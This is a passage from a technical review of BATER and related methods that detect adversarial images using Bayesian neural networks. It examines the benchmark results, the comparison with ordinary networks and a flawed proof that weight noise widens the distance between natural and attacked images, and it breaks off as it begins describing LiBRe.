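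Kernel density (KD) is the density half of the detector by Feinman and colleagues. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), by Ma and colleagues, estimates how fast the number of neighbouring images grows with distance from the input's hidden values, a rate that differs between natural and adversarial inputs. The odds test (ODD), by Roth and colleagues, uses the finding that adversarial images lie in particular directions from their originals, within cone-shaped regions. The joint layer test, by Raghuram and colleagues, combines statistical tests from several layers. It appears as ReBeL in the preprint and as JTLA in the journal version. Li and colleagues left out a well-known detector based on the Mahalanobis distance because the joint test had outperformed it in Raghuram and colleagues' experiments.

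The table gives the preprint's results. Each cell shows the AUC, then the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

| Data and attack | KD | LID | ODD | Joint layer test | BATER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 0.945 / 0.068 | 0.947 / 0.220 | 0.955 / 0.591 | 0.968 / 0.309 | 0.980 / 0.606 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.873 / 0.136 | 0.957 / 0.385 | 0.968 / 0.224 | 0.990 / 0.698 | 0.995 / 0.878 |
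| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.791 / 0.018 | 0.777 / 0.093 | 0.963 / 0.059 | 0.962 / 0.191 | 0.971 / 0.813 |
| MNIST, C&W | 0.932 / 0.196 | 0.785 / 0.079 | 0.968 / 0.212 | 0.980 / 0.630 | 0.999 / 0.974 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.933 / 0.421 | 0.888 / 0.152 | 0.952 / 0.898 | 0.992 / 0.885 | 0.999 / 0.972 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.801 / 0.062 | 0.861 / 0.170 | 0.967 / 0.607 | 0.975 / 0.382 | 0.989 / 0.733 |
| ImageNet-sub, C&W | 0.811 / 0.193 | 0.905 / 0.401 | 0.886 / 0.185 | 0.834 / 0.035 | 0.941 / 0.146 |
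| ImageNet-sub, FGSM | 0.914 / 0.460 | 0.983 / 0.772 | 0.844 / 0.042 | 0.842 / 0.045 | 0.989 / 0.569 |
| ImageNet-sub, PGD | 0.989 / 0.930 | 0.991 / 0.829 | 0.777 / 0.010 | 0.824 / 0.028 | 0.976 / 0.729 |

BATER has the highest AUC in eight of the nine rows. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST it also catches the most attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

In the row for PGD on CIFAR-10, BATER, the odds test and the joint test have AUCs within 0.01 of each other, but they detect very different shares of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were PGD images, each detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms at that rate. BATER would catch 81 of the attacks, the joint test 19 and the odds test 6.

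At a 10% false positive rate, the order reverses. BATER catches 91.7% of the PGD images, while the odds test and the joint test both catch 99.9%. BATER gives most PGD images clearly abnormal scores, but it scores about one in twelve as more natural than the most suspicious tenth of real photographs. Low false positive rates matter most in practice, which favours BATER, but an attacker who can try many images will eventually find some that it misses.

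ImageNet-sub is the most realistic of the three datasets, and BATER's results there are weaker. At a 1% false positive rate, LID catches more attacks than BATER under all three attack methods. Under PGD, KD and LID also beat BATER on AUC, and KD catches 93.0% of the attacks against BATER's 72.9%. Under C&W, BATER has the best AUC but catches only 14.6% of the attacks. Li and colleagues report that AUC as 0.941 in one place and 0.928 in another, with identical true positive rates, so one figure must be a mistake, though either would be the highest among the methods compared.

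With the same detection rule, KD catches 1.8% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 and 93.0% on ImageNet-sub. Because results can vary this much between datasets, a ranking based on three of them is not very stable. The claim in the preprint's abstract that BATER outperforms the state of the art holds for CIFAR-10 and MNIST but only partly for ImageNet-sub.

### What the comparison leaves unclear

The table compares complete systems, and two details make it hard to credit BATER's lead to random weights.

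Li and colleagues do not state which network the other detectors ran on. *Lecture 15* (Li, 2022), a set of teaching slides by BATER's first author, shows KD on an ordinary network, which suggests that the other detectors may have used one. If so, the attacks on the two networks would have produced different adversarial images, and BATER's lead could come from its network, its detection rule or the images. If all five detectors ran on the Bayesian network, the table would be a fair test of the detection rules, but it could not show whether random weights help.

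Li and colleagues mention training a classifier on attacked images for KD, LID and BATER, but not for the odds test or the joint test, BATER's closest rivals on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. BATER may therefore have had an advantage unrelated to its network, because it could adjust its layers and weights to each attack.

Allowing larger changes to an image makes the classifier easier to fool, but it may also make the attack easier to detect, as with high-confidence C&W. In the journal version, Li and colleagues limited FGSM and PGD to changes of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet-sub, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the last two limits are about 7.7 and 2.6.

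### A learned posterior or added noise?

Researchers disagree about whether BATER is Bayesian. Feng and colleagues left it out of their tests of Bayesian networks. They describe the method, developed by Li and colleagues, as adding Gaussian noise to all the parameters of a deterministic network, which would put it outside Bayesian inference.

Li and colleagues describe it differently. In both versions of the paper, they give each weight its own mean and standard deviation and set out the variational training objective. In the journal version, they state explicitly that they trained the network with Gaussian variational inference. They had also tried other training techniques, including one based on K-FAC, which allows the noise in different weights to be correlated, and got similar results.

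Two members of the team took a similar view in earlier work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adv-BNN* that adding noise blindly to every layer is not the best way to use randomness, and proposed learning a posterior instead. They aimed to classify adversarial images correctly rather than detect them. In the 2022 slides, Li also separates the two uses of randomness, putting a method that adds Gaussian noise to each layer's output under a different heading from BATER.

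On this evidence, Feng and colleagues' description is probably wrong about how the network was trained, but it is close to right about how the network processes an image. Each weight is its mean plus Gaussian noise, and it would be hard to tell from the hidden values of a few passes alone whether the size of that noise was learned or set by hand. The fitted standard deviations would show the difference, because variational training adapts them to each weight, while noise added by hand would normally follow a simple rule, such as the same size for every weight.

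It is unclear whether that difference affects detection. The similar results with K-FAC suggest that the exact form of the posterior is not critical, but training sets the noise in that case too. A direct test would keep the average weights of BATER's network and replace the learned standard deviations with a single fixed one. Li and colleagues instead compared their Bayesian network with an ordinary network that has no noise.

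## The same detector on a Bayesian and an ordinary network

BATER also works on an ordinary network. The hidden values are the same on every pass, so one pass is enough, and the other steps can stay as they are. Li and colleagues compared BATER on a Bayesian network and an ordinary one of the same architecture, using PGD as the attack on all three datasets.

### The automobile histograms

Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary VGG16, with fixed weights, and plotted its versions of the automobile histograms that motivated BATER, using the same three layers (23, 33 and 43). VGG16 has only 16 layers with weights, so this numbering must also count steps such as pooling. Each plot has separate curves for automobiles from the training set, automobiles from the test set and PGD images misclassified as automobiles.

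In the ordinary network, the PGD curve also differs from the two natural ones, but much less clearly than in the Bayesian network. Li and colleagues saw similarly clear differences in some other layers of the Bayesian network, and with other attacks and datasets.

The larger gap in the Bayesian network is unlikely to come from its extra passes, because each curve in the plots pools values from many images (the CIFAR-10 test set alone has 1,000 automobiles) and would be steady even with a single pass per image. The gap could come from the noise, from different average weights, or from PGD images that differed between the two networks.

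A plot is a poor guide to the size of a gap because one network's hidden values may be on a larger scale than another's. The AUC doesn't have this problem, because multiplying every score by ten would not change it.

### The results under PGD

Li and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each class. The table shows the average over ten classes for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the range over 143 classes for ImageNet-sub.

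| Dataset | BATER on the Bayesian network | BATER on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.984 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.968 | 0.538 |
| ImageNet-sub | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.85, centred near 0.40 |

BATER did better with the Bayesian network in every class of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, given a random PGD image and a random natural one, it ranked them wrongly about 46 times in 100 with the ordinary network and 3 times in 100 with the Bayesian one. On MNIST, it worked fairly well with the ordinary network, and the Bayesian one reduced its errors from about 8 in 100 to 2.

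Higher classification accuracy does not explain the gain. In the preprint, Li and colleagues report CIFAR-10 accuracy of 92.32% for the Bayesian network and 93.34% for the ordinary one.

The CIFAR-10 gap of 0.43 is more than twice the largest difference between any two detectors in the earlier comparison under the same attack. If random weights alone explain the gap, they turn a nearly useless detector into a very good one. That is a strong claim, and the ordinary network's figures are strange enough that they should be examined more closely.

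### AUCs below 0.5

An AUC of 0.10 is far from the 0.50 expected from guessing. It means that in nine out of ten pairs, the PGD image was closer to the reference histogram than the real photograph was. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would give an AUC of 0.90 for that class, which matches the Bayesian network's worst class. The same reversal occurred with entropy in the experiment on cats and dogs.

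Chance is an unlikely explanation for the low figures. ImageNet-sub has 6,858 test images, or about 48 per class, and about 38 of those remain after removing BATER's training share. With 38 natural and 38 adversarial images in a class, random scores would give AUCs centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a value of 0.10 is six standard deviations away. Some classes may have had far fewer successful attacks, which would make their AUCs noisier, but the AUCs would still scatter around 0.5, not 0.40.

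A possible reason is that PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. This can push an image so far into the wrong class that its hidden values look more typical of the class than those of a real photograph, which might show an unusual object or background. The reversed signal would be hard to use because an operator has to choose the direction before seeing the attack, and the direction seems to vary between classes. Choosing it afterwards for each class also inflates the result, because with a standard deviation of 0.07, classes with no signal would average about 0.55.

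The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.538 is close to guessing, so BATER's score fails on this network, but the hidden layers may still contain a usable signal. Suppose every natural image has a dispersion score near 1, while half of the adversarial images score 0.5 and the other half 1.5. The AUC would be 0.5, but a rule that flags any score more than 0.3 away from 1 would catch every attack without a false alarm. BATER's logistic regression cannot learn such a rule from a single score, because its output can only rise or only fall as the score increases.

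A different statistic may also work where the dispersion score fails. In the earlier comparison, kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality had AUCs of about 0.99 on ImageNet-sub under PGD. If Li and colleagues ran those detectors on the ordinary network, as seems likely for kernel density, then that network's hidden layers contain enough information to separate PGD images from natural ones almost perfectly, and BATER's summary of those layers loses it.

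### Which images and which layers?

Li and colleagues name two differences between the two versions of BATER. The ordinary network has fixed weights, and it gets one pass per image, while the Bayesian network gets several (four in the preprint). The versions probably differed in other ways that the paper doesn't mention.

Li and colleagues trained the two networks separately and report results for only one network of each kind per dataset. Even two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points would give somewhat different AUCs. This variation is probably too small to explain a gap of 0.43, but the MNIST gap of 0.07 is harder to judge without repeated training runs.

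They also don't say explicitly whether they attacked each network separately, but their description implies it, because the attacker in this test works from the classifier and they adapted PGD to the Bayesian network's randomness. In that case, they would have tested BATER on a different set of adversarial images for each network. If PGD fooled the ordinary network more thoroughly, that network's images may have ended up deeper inside the wrong class, where their hidden values could look more typical.

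The choice of layers is a more serious problem. BATER needs attacked images both to choose its layers and to fit its regression. A fair comparison has to repeat both steps on the ordinary network, because its most useful layers may be different ones. There are several reasons to doubt that this happened:

- In the appendix to the preprint, Li and colleagues list one set of selected layers for each attack and none for the ordinary network.
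- In the journal version, they describe the detection method as the same for both networks, and refer to an algorithm that takes the selected layers and an already fitted regression as inputs.
- A regression fitted to the ordinary network's own scores should have learned the right sign. If low scores indicate an attack, the fitted weight is negative, and the AUC on new images should usually end up above 0.5.

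The last point is the most telling, but it is not conclusive. Li and colleagues may have fitted one regression for all 143 classes and then calculated the AUC within each class. The regression could then do well overall but get the direction wrong in many classes, for example if most PGD images ended up in classes where natural images also have high scores. Or they may have calculated the AUC directly from the distances.

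If they did reuse the Bayesian network's layers and regression, the figures for the ordinary network understate what BATER can do there. The gap depends on how different the two networks' layers are, and measuring it would require a new run with the layers and regression chosen separately for the ordinary network.

A better-matched ordinary network is easy to build by setting every weight of the Bayesian network to its posterior mean. *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Däubener, Frank and colleagues, 2020) uses such a network to attack the Bayesian one with less computation, since an attacker then needs only one gradient instead of an average over many draws. In BATER's comparison, this network would remove the difference in training. The attacked images that both versions misclassify could also serve as a common test set.

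With this twin, a researcher could run BATER with the noise off, with one noisy pass, and with four noisy passes. If the version without noise reached an AUC of 0.968 on CIFAR-10, the benefit would come from what training with noise does to the average weights. If the AUC rose only when the noise was on, the random weights would be helping at test time.

### One pass and four passes

The test closest to such a control is in the journal version, where Li and colleagues varied the number of passes through the Bayesian network, using MNIST and PGD attacks with a limit of 0.3. Detection was better with four passes than with one, and further passes added little.

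The single-pass result is the useful one for comparing the two networks, because each gets one pass. Four passes did better, so some of the Bayesian network's lead on MNIST comes from running it more than once. The test doesn't cover CIFAR-10, where the gap between the two networks is six times as large.

An improvement that levels off is also what one would expect if the extra passes only average out noise that the random weights put there. Suppose adversarial images score 2 points higher than natural ones on average, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Now let the random weights add separate noise, also with a standard deviation of 1, on each pass. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the passes simply average, the AUC depends on the number of passes like this:

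| Passes | Variance within each group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.92 |

A network without noise would get 0.92 in a single pass. In this example, going from one pass to four helps a lot, but the random weights contribute nothing. BATER pools values into a histogram before computing a distance, so its passes don't average quite this simply, but the quick rise and plateau would be much the same.

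Even a very large layer can have a histogram that moves noticeably from one pass to the next, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. A single draw of the weights therefore shifts a whole map of hidden values together, and a layer with 65,536 values in 64 maps gets far fewer than 65,536 independent samples of the noise.

When they explain the pass-count test, Li and colleagues divide their case for BATER into two parts. The first is that natural and adversarial images differ more in a Bayesian network than in an ordinary one. They write that "we cannot prove this part theoretically" and rely on observations such as the automobile histograms. The second is that repeated passes enlarge the difference, and they offer a mathematical argument for this. The comparison between the two networks is therefore their main evidence for the first part, and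 the uncertainty about layers and images weakens that evidence considerably.

### Matched scores on unfamiliar data

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, used several scores to compare Bayesian and ordinary networks. They tested whether classifiers trained on few images can recognise unfamiliar ones. They didn't study attacks. A network trained on MNIST digits, for example, had to flag pictures of clothes, Japanese characters, letters from other alphabets and letters in unusual fonts.

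They took four scores for ordinary networks and built a Bayesian counterpart of each:

- **Entropy** comes from the ordinary network's single prediction or the Bayesian network's average one.
- **Maximum logit** is the largest of the raw class scores. A low value suggests an unfamiliar image.
- **Nearest-neighbour distance** compares the image's list of logits with those of training images, and uses the distance to the fifth or tenth closest.
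- **Class-conditional distance** adds the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the average distance to the others, so that images lying between classes also get a high score.

For the last three scores, the Bayesian version averages the logits over 500 weight draws and then applies the same formula. The fifth Bayesian score is mutual information, which has no counterpart in an ordinary network. The table gives AUCs averaged over four unfamiliar datasets, for networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

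| Score | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Bayesian | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Maximum logit | 0.504 | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.854 | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Class-conditional distance | 0.870 | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Mutual information | none | 0.904 | none | 0.687 |

The maximum-logit row for MNIST closely resembles BATER's result on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network is at the level of guessing, and the Bayesian one is 0.43 higher. However, the maximum logit alone understates how well the ordinary network can recognise unfamiliar images. Nearest-neighbour distance, computed from the same ten logits, gets 0.854 on the ordinary network, and the Bayesian advantage shrinks to 0.01.

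The ordinary network's maximum logit was an unreliable detector on Omniglot, the collection of letters from other alphabets. Its AUC was 0.056 after training on 500 digits, 0.284 after 1,000 and 0.592 after 5,000. Reversing the score's sign because of the first figure would make it worse than guessing with the largest training set. The nearest-neighbour distance had an AUC above 0.98 throughout, and it did better with the ordinary network than with the Bayesian one at all three sizes.

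Raina and Schmah used the same formula for both networks, but they trained the networks separately and gave the Bayesian one 500 passes and the ordinary one a single pass. With 1,000 digits, the Bayesian network classified 95.22% of MNIST images correctly and the ordinary one 88.26%, so its advantage in detection may come from having learned the digits better. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because with 5,000 digits the two networks were close, at 97.92% and 97.01%, and the average AUC for the maximum logit was still 0.964 for the Bayesian network and 0.761 for the ordinary one.

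Regularisation could also explain the Bayesian network's advantage. The Bayesian network had a tuned prior that discourages extreme weights, while the ordinary network was trained only to fit the labels, which tends to make a network overconfident with so few images. On CIFAR-10, both networks started from weights already trained on a large photo collection, and the Bayesian advantage was never more than 0.02. An ordinary network with a well-chosen penalty on large weights might close much of the gap on MNIST as well, though Raina and Schmah didn't test one.

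The disagreement between draws seems to have contributed little. The best score on each dataset uses logits averaged over 500 draws, which removes that disagreement. Mutual information, which measures only disagreement, did slightly worse than entropy on MNIST and was the weakest Bayesian score on CIFAR-10. Raina and Schmah attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the prior, which was a single Gaussian for each weight, whereas their MNIST network used a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians.

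## Does weight noise have to widen the gap? The mathematical argument

Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that random weights should help, because noise in the weights increases the distance between hidden values before and after an attack. If this were true for every dataset and attack, the doubts about individual experiments would matter less.

### Noise in a single layer

Take a layer that multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by random weights and adds up the results. The weight from input j to output i has mean μᵢⱼ and standard deviation σᵢⱼ. If the weights are independent and the inputs fixed, output i has

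mean = Σⱼ μᵢⱼ xⱼ and variance = Σⱼ σᵢⱼ² xⱼ².

*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) uses these formulas to speed up training. Gaussian weights give Gaussian outputs, so a program can sample the outputs directly instead of sampling the weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, that takes a thousand random numbers per image instead of a million.

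The output's variance depends on the inputs. If every weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) give an output with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the inputs (2, 0, 2, 1) give 0.3. An attack that enlarges the values entering a layer therefore also makes the values leaving it more variable. This may explain why *Adversarial Image Detection Based on Bayesian Neural Layers* (Ávila Moreno, Hortúa and Mora-Valencia, 2025), which applied a procedure based on BATER, found wider hidden-layer distributions under PGD when the network was Bayesian.

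An ordinary network could provide the same signal, though. When all the weights have equal noise, the variance is σ² times the sum of the squared inputs, which is 4 in the first case and 9 in the second. One pass through a network with fixed weights produces the layer's inputs, and a detector can square and add them without drawing any random numbers.

Noise levels learned from data could give a detector more information. Suppose the first three weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the fourth has 0.5, because the training images rarely activated the fourth input. The inputs (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1) have the same sum of squares, but their outputs have standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.52. With noise of one fixed size, both outputs would have the same standard deviation. If a posterior helps detection in a way that arbitrary noise cannot, this is probably how. Even here, one pass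 is enough if the detector has the weights' standard deviations.

The calculation is harder in deep networks because the noise from one layer makes the inputs to the next layer random too. *Flipout* (2018) also notes that sampling outputs directly is exact only for fully connected layers that do not share weights. In a convolutional layer, each output still has the variance given above for fixed inputs, but outputs at different positions use the same weights, so they vary together. Repeated passes handle both problems simply, so they may be worth the extra computation even when a longer calculation could provide the same information.

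### Proposition 1

Li and colleagues state their general argument as Proposition 1. It concerns a model f(x, w) with a random input x and random weights w. The distribution of the weights must be symmetric about its mean, w₀. The proposition also assumes that the gradient ∇ₓf(x, w), which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, is approximately a linear function of the weights around w₀. It then claims that

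D( f(x + δ, w), f(x, w) ) ≥ D( f(x + δ, w₀), f(x, w₀) ).

Here δ is the attacker's change to the image, and D is any translation-invariant distance, meaning it stays the same when both distributions shift by the same amount. The left side compares attacked and unattacked outputs in the random network, and the right side compares them in an ordinary network that uses the average weights.

The proposition applies to any symmetric weight noise, whether or not it comes from a posterior. The paper's example is a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight. Even a correct proof would therefore support using random weights in general, not Bayesian inference specifically.

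The proposition also doesn't match the experiment that compared BATER on two networks. It assumes that the ordinary network uses the random network's average weights, and it uses the same δ for both networks. In the experiment, the ordinary network was trained separately, and PGD probably produced different images for it.

The number of passes does not appear either, because D compares complete distributions. More passes make the estimate of the left side more accurate but do not change its value, although Li and colleagues describe the proposition as showing that multiple passes enlarge the difference.

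### The proof for the 1-Wasserstein distance

Li and colleagues begin with the distance that BATER uses. Let a be the change that the attack causes at the average weights, δ·∇ₓf(x, w₀), and let b be the extra change due to the noise. Because b is proportional to w − w₀, its average is zero.

1. They treat the attack's effect as linear, so that f(x + δ, w) − f(x, w) ≈ δ·∇ₓf(x, w).
2. They replace the distance between the two output distributions with the average size of this change.
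3. They treat the gradient as linear in the weights, which turns the change into a + b.
4. The weights are symmetric about w₀, so b and −b are equally likely, and |a + b| has the same average as |a − b|.
5. The average of |a + b| and |a − b| is never below |a|. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, for example, the two values are 0.4 and 0.2, and their average is 0.3.
6. They equate the average of |a| with the distance in the ordinary network.

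The linear approximations are rough for a deep network under an attack as strong as PGD, but if one accepts them, steps 3 to 5 are valid.

The error is in step 2. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) gives the standard definition of the Wasserstein distance, which takes a minimum over all ways of pairing the values of one distribution with those of the other, to find the pairing whose values are closest on average. BATER's appendix instead takes the minimum over ways of pairing images with weights. The network draws its weights independently of the image, so there is only one such pairing and nothing to minimise.

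The remaining term is the average change when each image keeps the same weight draw before and after the attack. This is one way to pair the outputs, and another may give a smaller average change. Suppose two draws give an image the hidden values 0 and 1, and after the attack the same draws give 1 and 0. The average change is 1, but the distance between the two distributions is 0.

The average change is therefore only an upper bound on the distance. Step 6 makes the same replacement for the ordinary network when x ranges over many images. The proof shows that one upper bound is at least as large as the other, which does not settle the order of the distances. (If one number is at most 5 and another is at most 3, the first may still be smaller.)

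The proof applies to a different experiment, in which a researcher has both the original and the attacked image, runs them through the network with the same weight draw, and measures how far each hidden value moves between them. Under the linear approximations, the average movement is at least as large with noise as without. A detector in use doesn't have the original, so it cannot make this measurement.

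### What remains true

The inequality can be repaired for a single image. An ordinary network gives one hidden value before the attack and one after it, so the distance is the absolute difference between them, which is |a| under the linear approximation.

The means give a lower bound on the distance in the random network. *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (2021) proves that the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the distance between their means. For example, shifting the centre of a pile of sand by one metre requires moving the grains by at least a metre on average. Under the linear approximations, the noise term b has mean zero, so the means differ by a and the distance is at least |a|. This argument doesn't need the weights to be symmetric.

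The guaranteed gain may be zero. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* shows that the distance equals the difference in means when one distribution is a shifted copy of the other. If f = x + w and the attack raises x by 0.1, the whole distribution moves by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1 with or without the noise w. The noise adds a gain only if its effect depends on the input, as it does when the network multiplies x by a random weight.

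### Where noise shrinks the distance

The proposition is not true in general. The table shows small examples, which are elementary calculations and do not come from the paper. In each one, the attack raises x by 0.1, and every w is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Hidden values | Images before the attack | Distance measure | Weights fixed at their mean | Random weights |
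|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + w | x = 0 | Total variation | 1 | 0.04 |
| (x² − 1)/2 + w | x = 1 and x = −1 | 1-Wasserstein | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| x + w₁ and −x + w₂, pooled | x = 0 | 1-Wasserstein | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| max(0, x + w) | x = 0 | 1-Wasserstein | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. No detector that uses a single value can have a true positive rate that exceeds its false positive rate by more than this amount. The hidden values 0 and 0.1 are perfectly distinguishable without noise, but noise turns them into two broad, almost identical bell curves.

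Li and colleagues give a separate proof for general distances, which should cover total variation. The proof starts by subtracting f(x, w) from both distributions and appealing to translation invariance. But *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) states this property for a fixed shift, and f(x, w) is random. In the example, subtracting the noise turns the two overlapping bell curves back into two separate points, and the distance rises from 0.04 to 1.

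The proof then loses a factor of two when its last lines equate half of the distance between a and 0 with the whole distance in the ordinary network. Li and colleagues may have meant half of the distance between 2a and 0, which would work for a Wasserstein distance because doubling the values doubles the distance. But the total variation distance between two distinct points is 1 however far apart they are, so half of it is still 0.5.

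These mistakes matter in practice because Li and colleagues suggest that BATER could also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the x + w example, adding noise reduces this divergence from infinity to 0.005.

The example with two images shows that the 1-Wasserstein version can fail too. Both images have the hidden value 0 in the ordinary network. The attack moves them to 0.105 and −0.095, so the distance is 0.1. The two changes nearly cancel, and the noise blurs the remaining difference, because a bell curve is almost the same as a mixture of two bell curves with slightly different centres. The gradient in this example doesn't depend on w, so the proposition's assumption about the gradient holds exactly.

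*Asymptotics of smoothed Wasserstein distances in the small noise regime* (2022) shows a similar effect for the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared movements. Adding a little Gaussian noise to a single point and to a pair of points can bring the two distributions closer.

The third row of the table matters most for BATER, which pools the values of a layer into one histogram. In this row, one value rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, so the mean of the histogram does not change. The lower bound from the means is therefore zero, and the noise removes nearly all of the distance. The repaired inequality applies to individual hidden values, or to the full list of them, but not to a pooled histogram, even when there is only one image, as in this row.

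The linear approximation fails in the last row because the function max(0, ·), which many networks apply after each layer, has a kink at zero. Without noise, the neuron's output rises by the full 0.1, but with noise, x + w is negative in about half of the draws, and the output then stays at zero. The effect reverses for a neuron well below zero, because an ordinary network shows no change, while some draws lift the random network's neuron above zero. Whether noise helps therefore depends on the neuron.

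Stronger noise can narrow the gap more. *Mean convergence rates for Gaussian-smoothed Wasserstein distances and classical Wasserstein distances* (2025) proves that adding the same Gaussian noise to two distributions lowers their Wasserstein distance by at most a constant times σ. For the 1-Wasserstein distance between distributions of single values, the constant is at most 1.6. A distance of 0.1 therefore cannot fall below 0.084 if σ is 0.01, but at σ = 1 the bound allows a drop of 1.6, which is more than the whole distance. The examples use strong noise to make the effect obvious, and a trained network may have much less.

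They show that the size and direction of the noise's effect depend on the network, so the proposition can't explain the gap between the Bayesian and ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. They don't show that noise harms BATER in practice.

### A larger distance is not always easier to detect

Ávila Moreno and colleagues state that larger distances imply better detection. That would be true if nothing else changed, but noise also increases the variation within each group.

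Suppose a layer computes f = wx, where natural images have x = 1 and adversarial ones have x = 1.5. If w is fixed at 1, the outputs are 1 and 1.5, so the 1-Wasserstein distance between them is 0.5 and the AUC is 1. If w is instead Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the outputs are Gaussian with means 1 and 1.5 and standard deviations 1 and 1.5. The distance rises to 0.58, as Li and colleagues would predict, but the AUC from a single draw of w per input falls to 0.61.

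Averaging the detector's output over more draws reduces the loss. The AUC is 0.71 with four draws and 0.997 with a hundred, which is close to but still below what the ordinary network achieves in one pass. A real layer has many hidden values, which average out some of the noise even in a single pass, so the loss would normally be smaller than in this example.

The distance in the proposition also differs from the one BATER measures. The proposition compares an attacked image with its original, while BATER compares it with training images of the predicted class.

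These two distances can change in opposite directions. Suppose trucks have a hidden value of 0 and automobiles have a value of 3. An attack makes the network classify a truck as an automobile and moves its hidden value to 2, which is 2 away from its original value and 1 away from the automobiles. If random weights increased the movement to 3, the image would be further from its original but would have the same hidden value as an automobile. The movement could also take the image away from both classes, which would make detection easier, but the proposition doesn't specify the direction.

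BATER works when adversarial images have higher dispersion scores than natural ones, but noise can raise both. Suppose natural images score 1 and adversarial images score 2, with little variation within each group. If noise adds 1 to the natural scores and 0.5 to the adversarial ones, both scores rise but the gap between them halves. A useful theorem would have to compare both an attacked image and a natural image with the same reference histogram, and account for the variation within each group.

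### Random weights cannot add information about the image

Processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. This standard result in information theory, called the data-processing inequality, limits what any hidden layer can reveal. A network's weights are sampled independently of whether an image is adversarial, so any evidence of tampering in the hidden values must already be in the image.

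A detector that has the image and a copy of the random network can draw weights, run the image through the network and compute the hidden values itself. The best possible detector based on the image is therefore at least as good as the best possible one based on hidden values, whatever the distribution of the weights.

The same reasoning applies within a network if only one layer is random. That layer's outputs depend only on the values entering it and on noise independent of the image. A detector that reads the incoming values could simulate the noise, so the layer's outputs give an ideal detector no information beyond those values. If the noise is added to a layer's output, an ideal detector would do at least as well with the output before the addition.

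A layer with random weights can still reveal more than the same layer with fixed weights. Suppose that w in f = wx now has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If w is fixed at its mean, the output is 0 for every x. If w is random, the outputs spread out in proportion to x. A detector can then distinguish x = 1 from x = 1.5 with an AUC of 0.63 by comparing the absolute values of single outputs, or 0.96 by comparing average squares over 20 draws. However, a detector could have read x perfectly from the layer's input.

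BATER's detector is far from ideal because it reduces each layer to a single distance. Random weights might turn a pattern it would otherwise miss into a wider histogram that it can detect. For example, if a layer's learned noise is largest for rarely used inputs, a tampered image that activates those inputs would visibly widen the histogram. The histogram from an ordinary network with the same average weights might look normal.

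In this case, the posterior adds information about the training data, because its standard deviations show which weights the training images left uncertain. An ordinary network has no such standard deviations, but a detector can get similar information directly from the training images, as the kernel density detector by Feinman and colleagues does.

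## LiBRe: making only the last layers random

The effect of weight noise depends on the network, so one can try to train a network in which the noise affects tampered images differently. *LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) does this with random weights in only a few layers near the output. Its detector, Lightweight Bayesian Refinement, measures how much an image's hidden values vary between weight draws. BATER's pooled histogram cannot isolate this variation.

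### Twenty copies of one block

LiBRe starts from an ordinary network that is already trained. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Deng and colleagues downloaded a ResNet-50. They replaced its last residual block, a small group of convolutional layers just before the output layer, with 20 copies of itself. Drawing weights means picking one of the copies. All the other layers keep a single set of weights, so an image passes through the early layers once and only the last block runs 20 times.

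Written as a distribution over the weights, this is

q(w) = (1/C) Σ δ(w_b − w_b⁽ᶜ⁾) δ(w_s − w_s⁽⁰⁾),

where w_b stands for the weights of the copied block, w_s for the shared weights and C for the number of copies. Each δ puts all the probability on a single point. Deng and colleagues preferred separate copies to a Gaussian for each weight because Gaussian approximations tend to settle around one good solution, while the copies might cover several.

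Training maximises the usual variational objective, the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the prior. That divergence is infinite between a set of single points and a Gaussian prior, so Deng and colleagues treat each point as a very narrow Gaussian, as they explain in their slides. The KL term then reduces to weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, with strength λ for the shared weights and λ/C for each copy.

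This simplification removes the mechanism that sets the amount of noise in a network with Gaussian weights. Weight decay pulls every copy towards zero but does not set how far apart the copies should be, so their disagreement depends on the rest of the training procedure.

### A separate draw for each image

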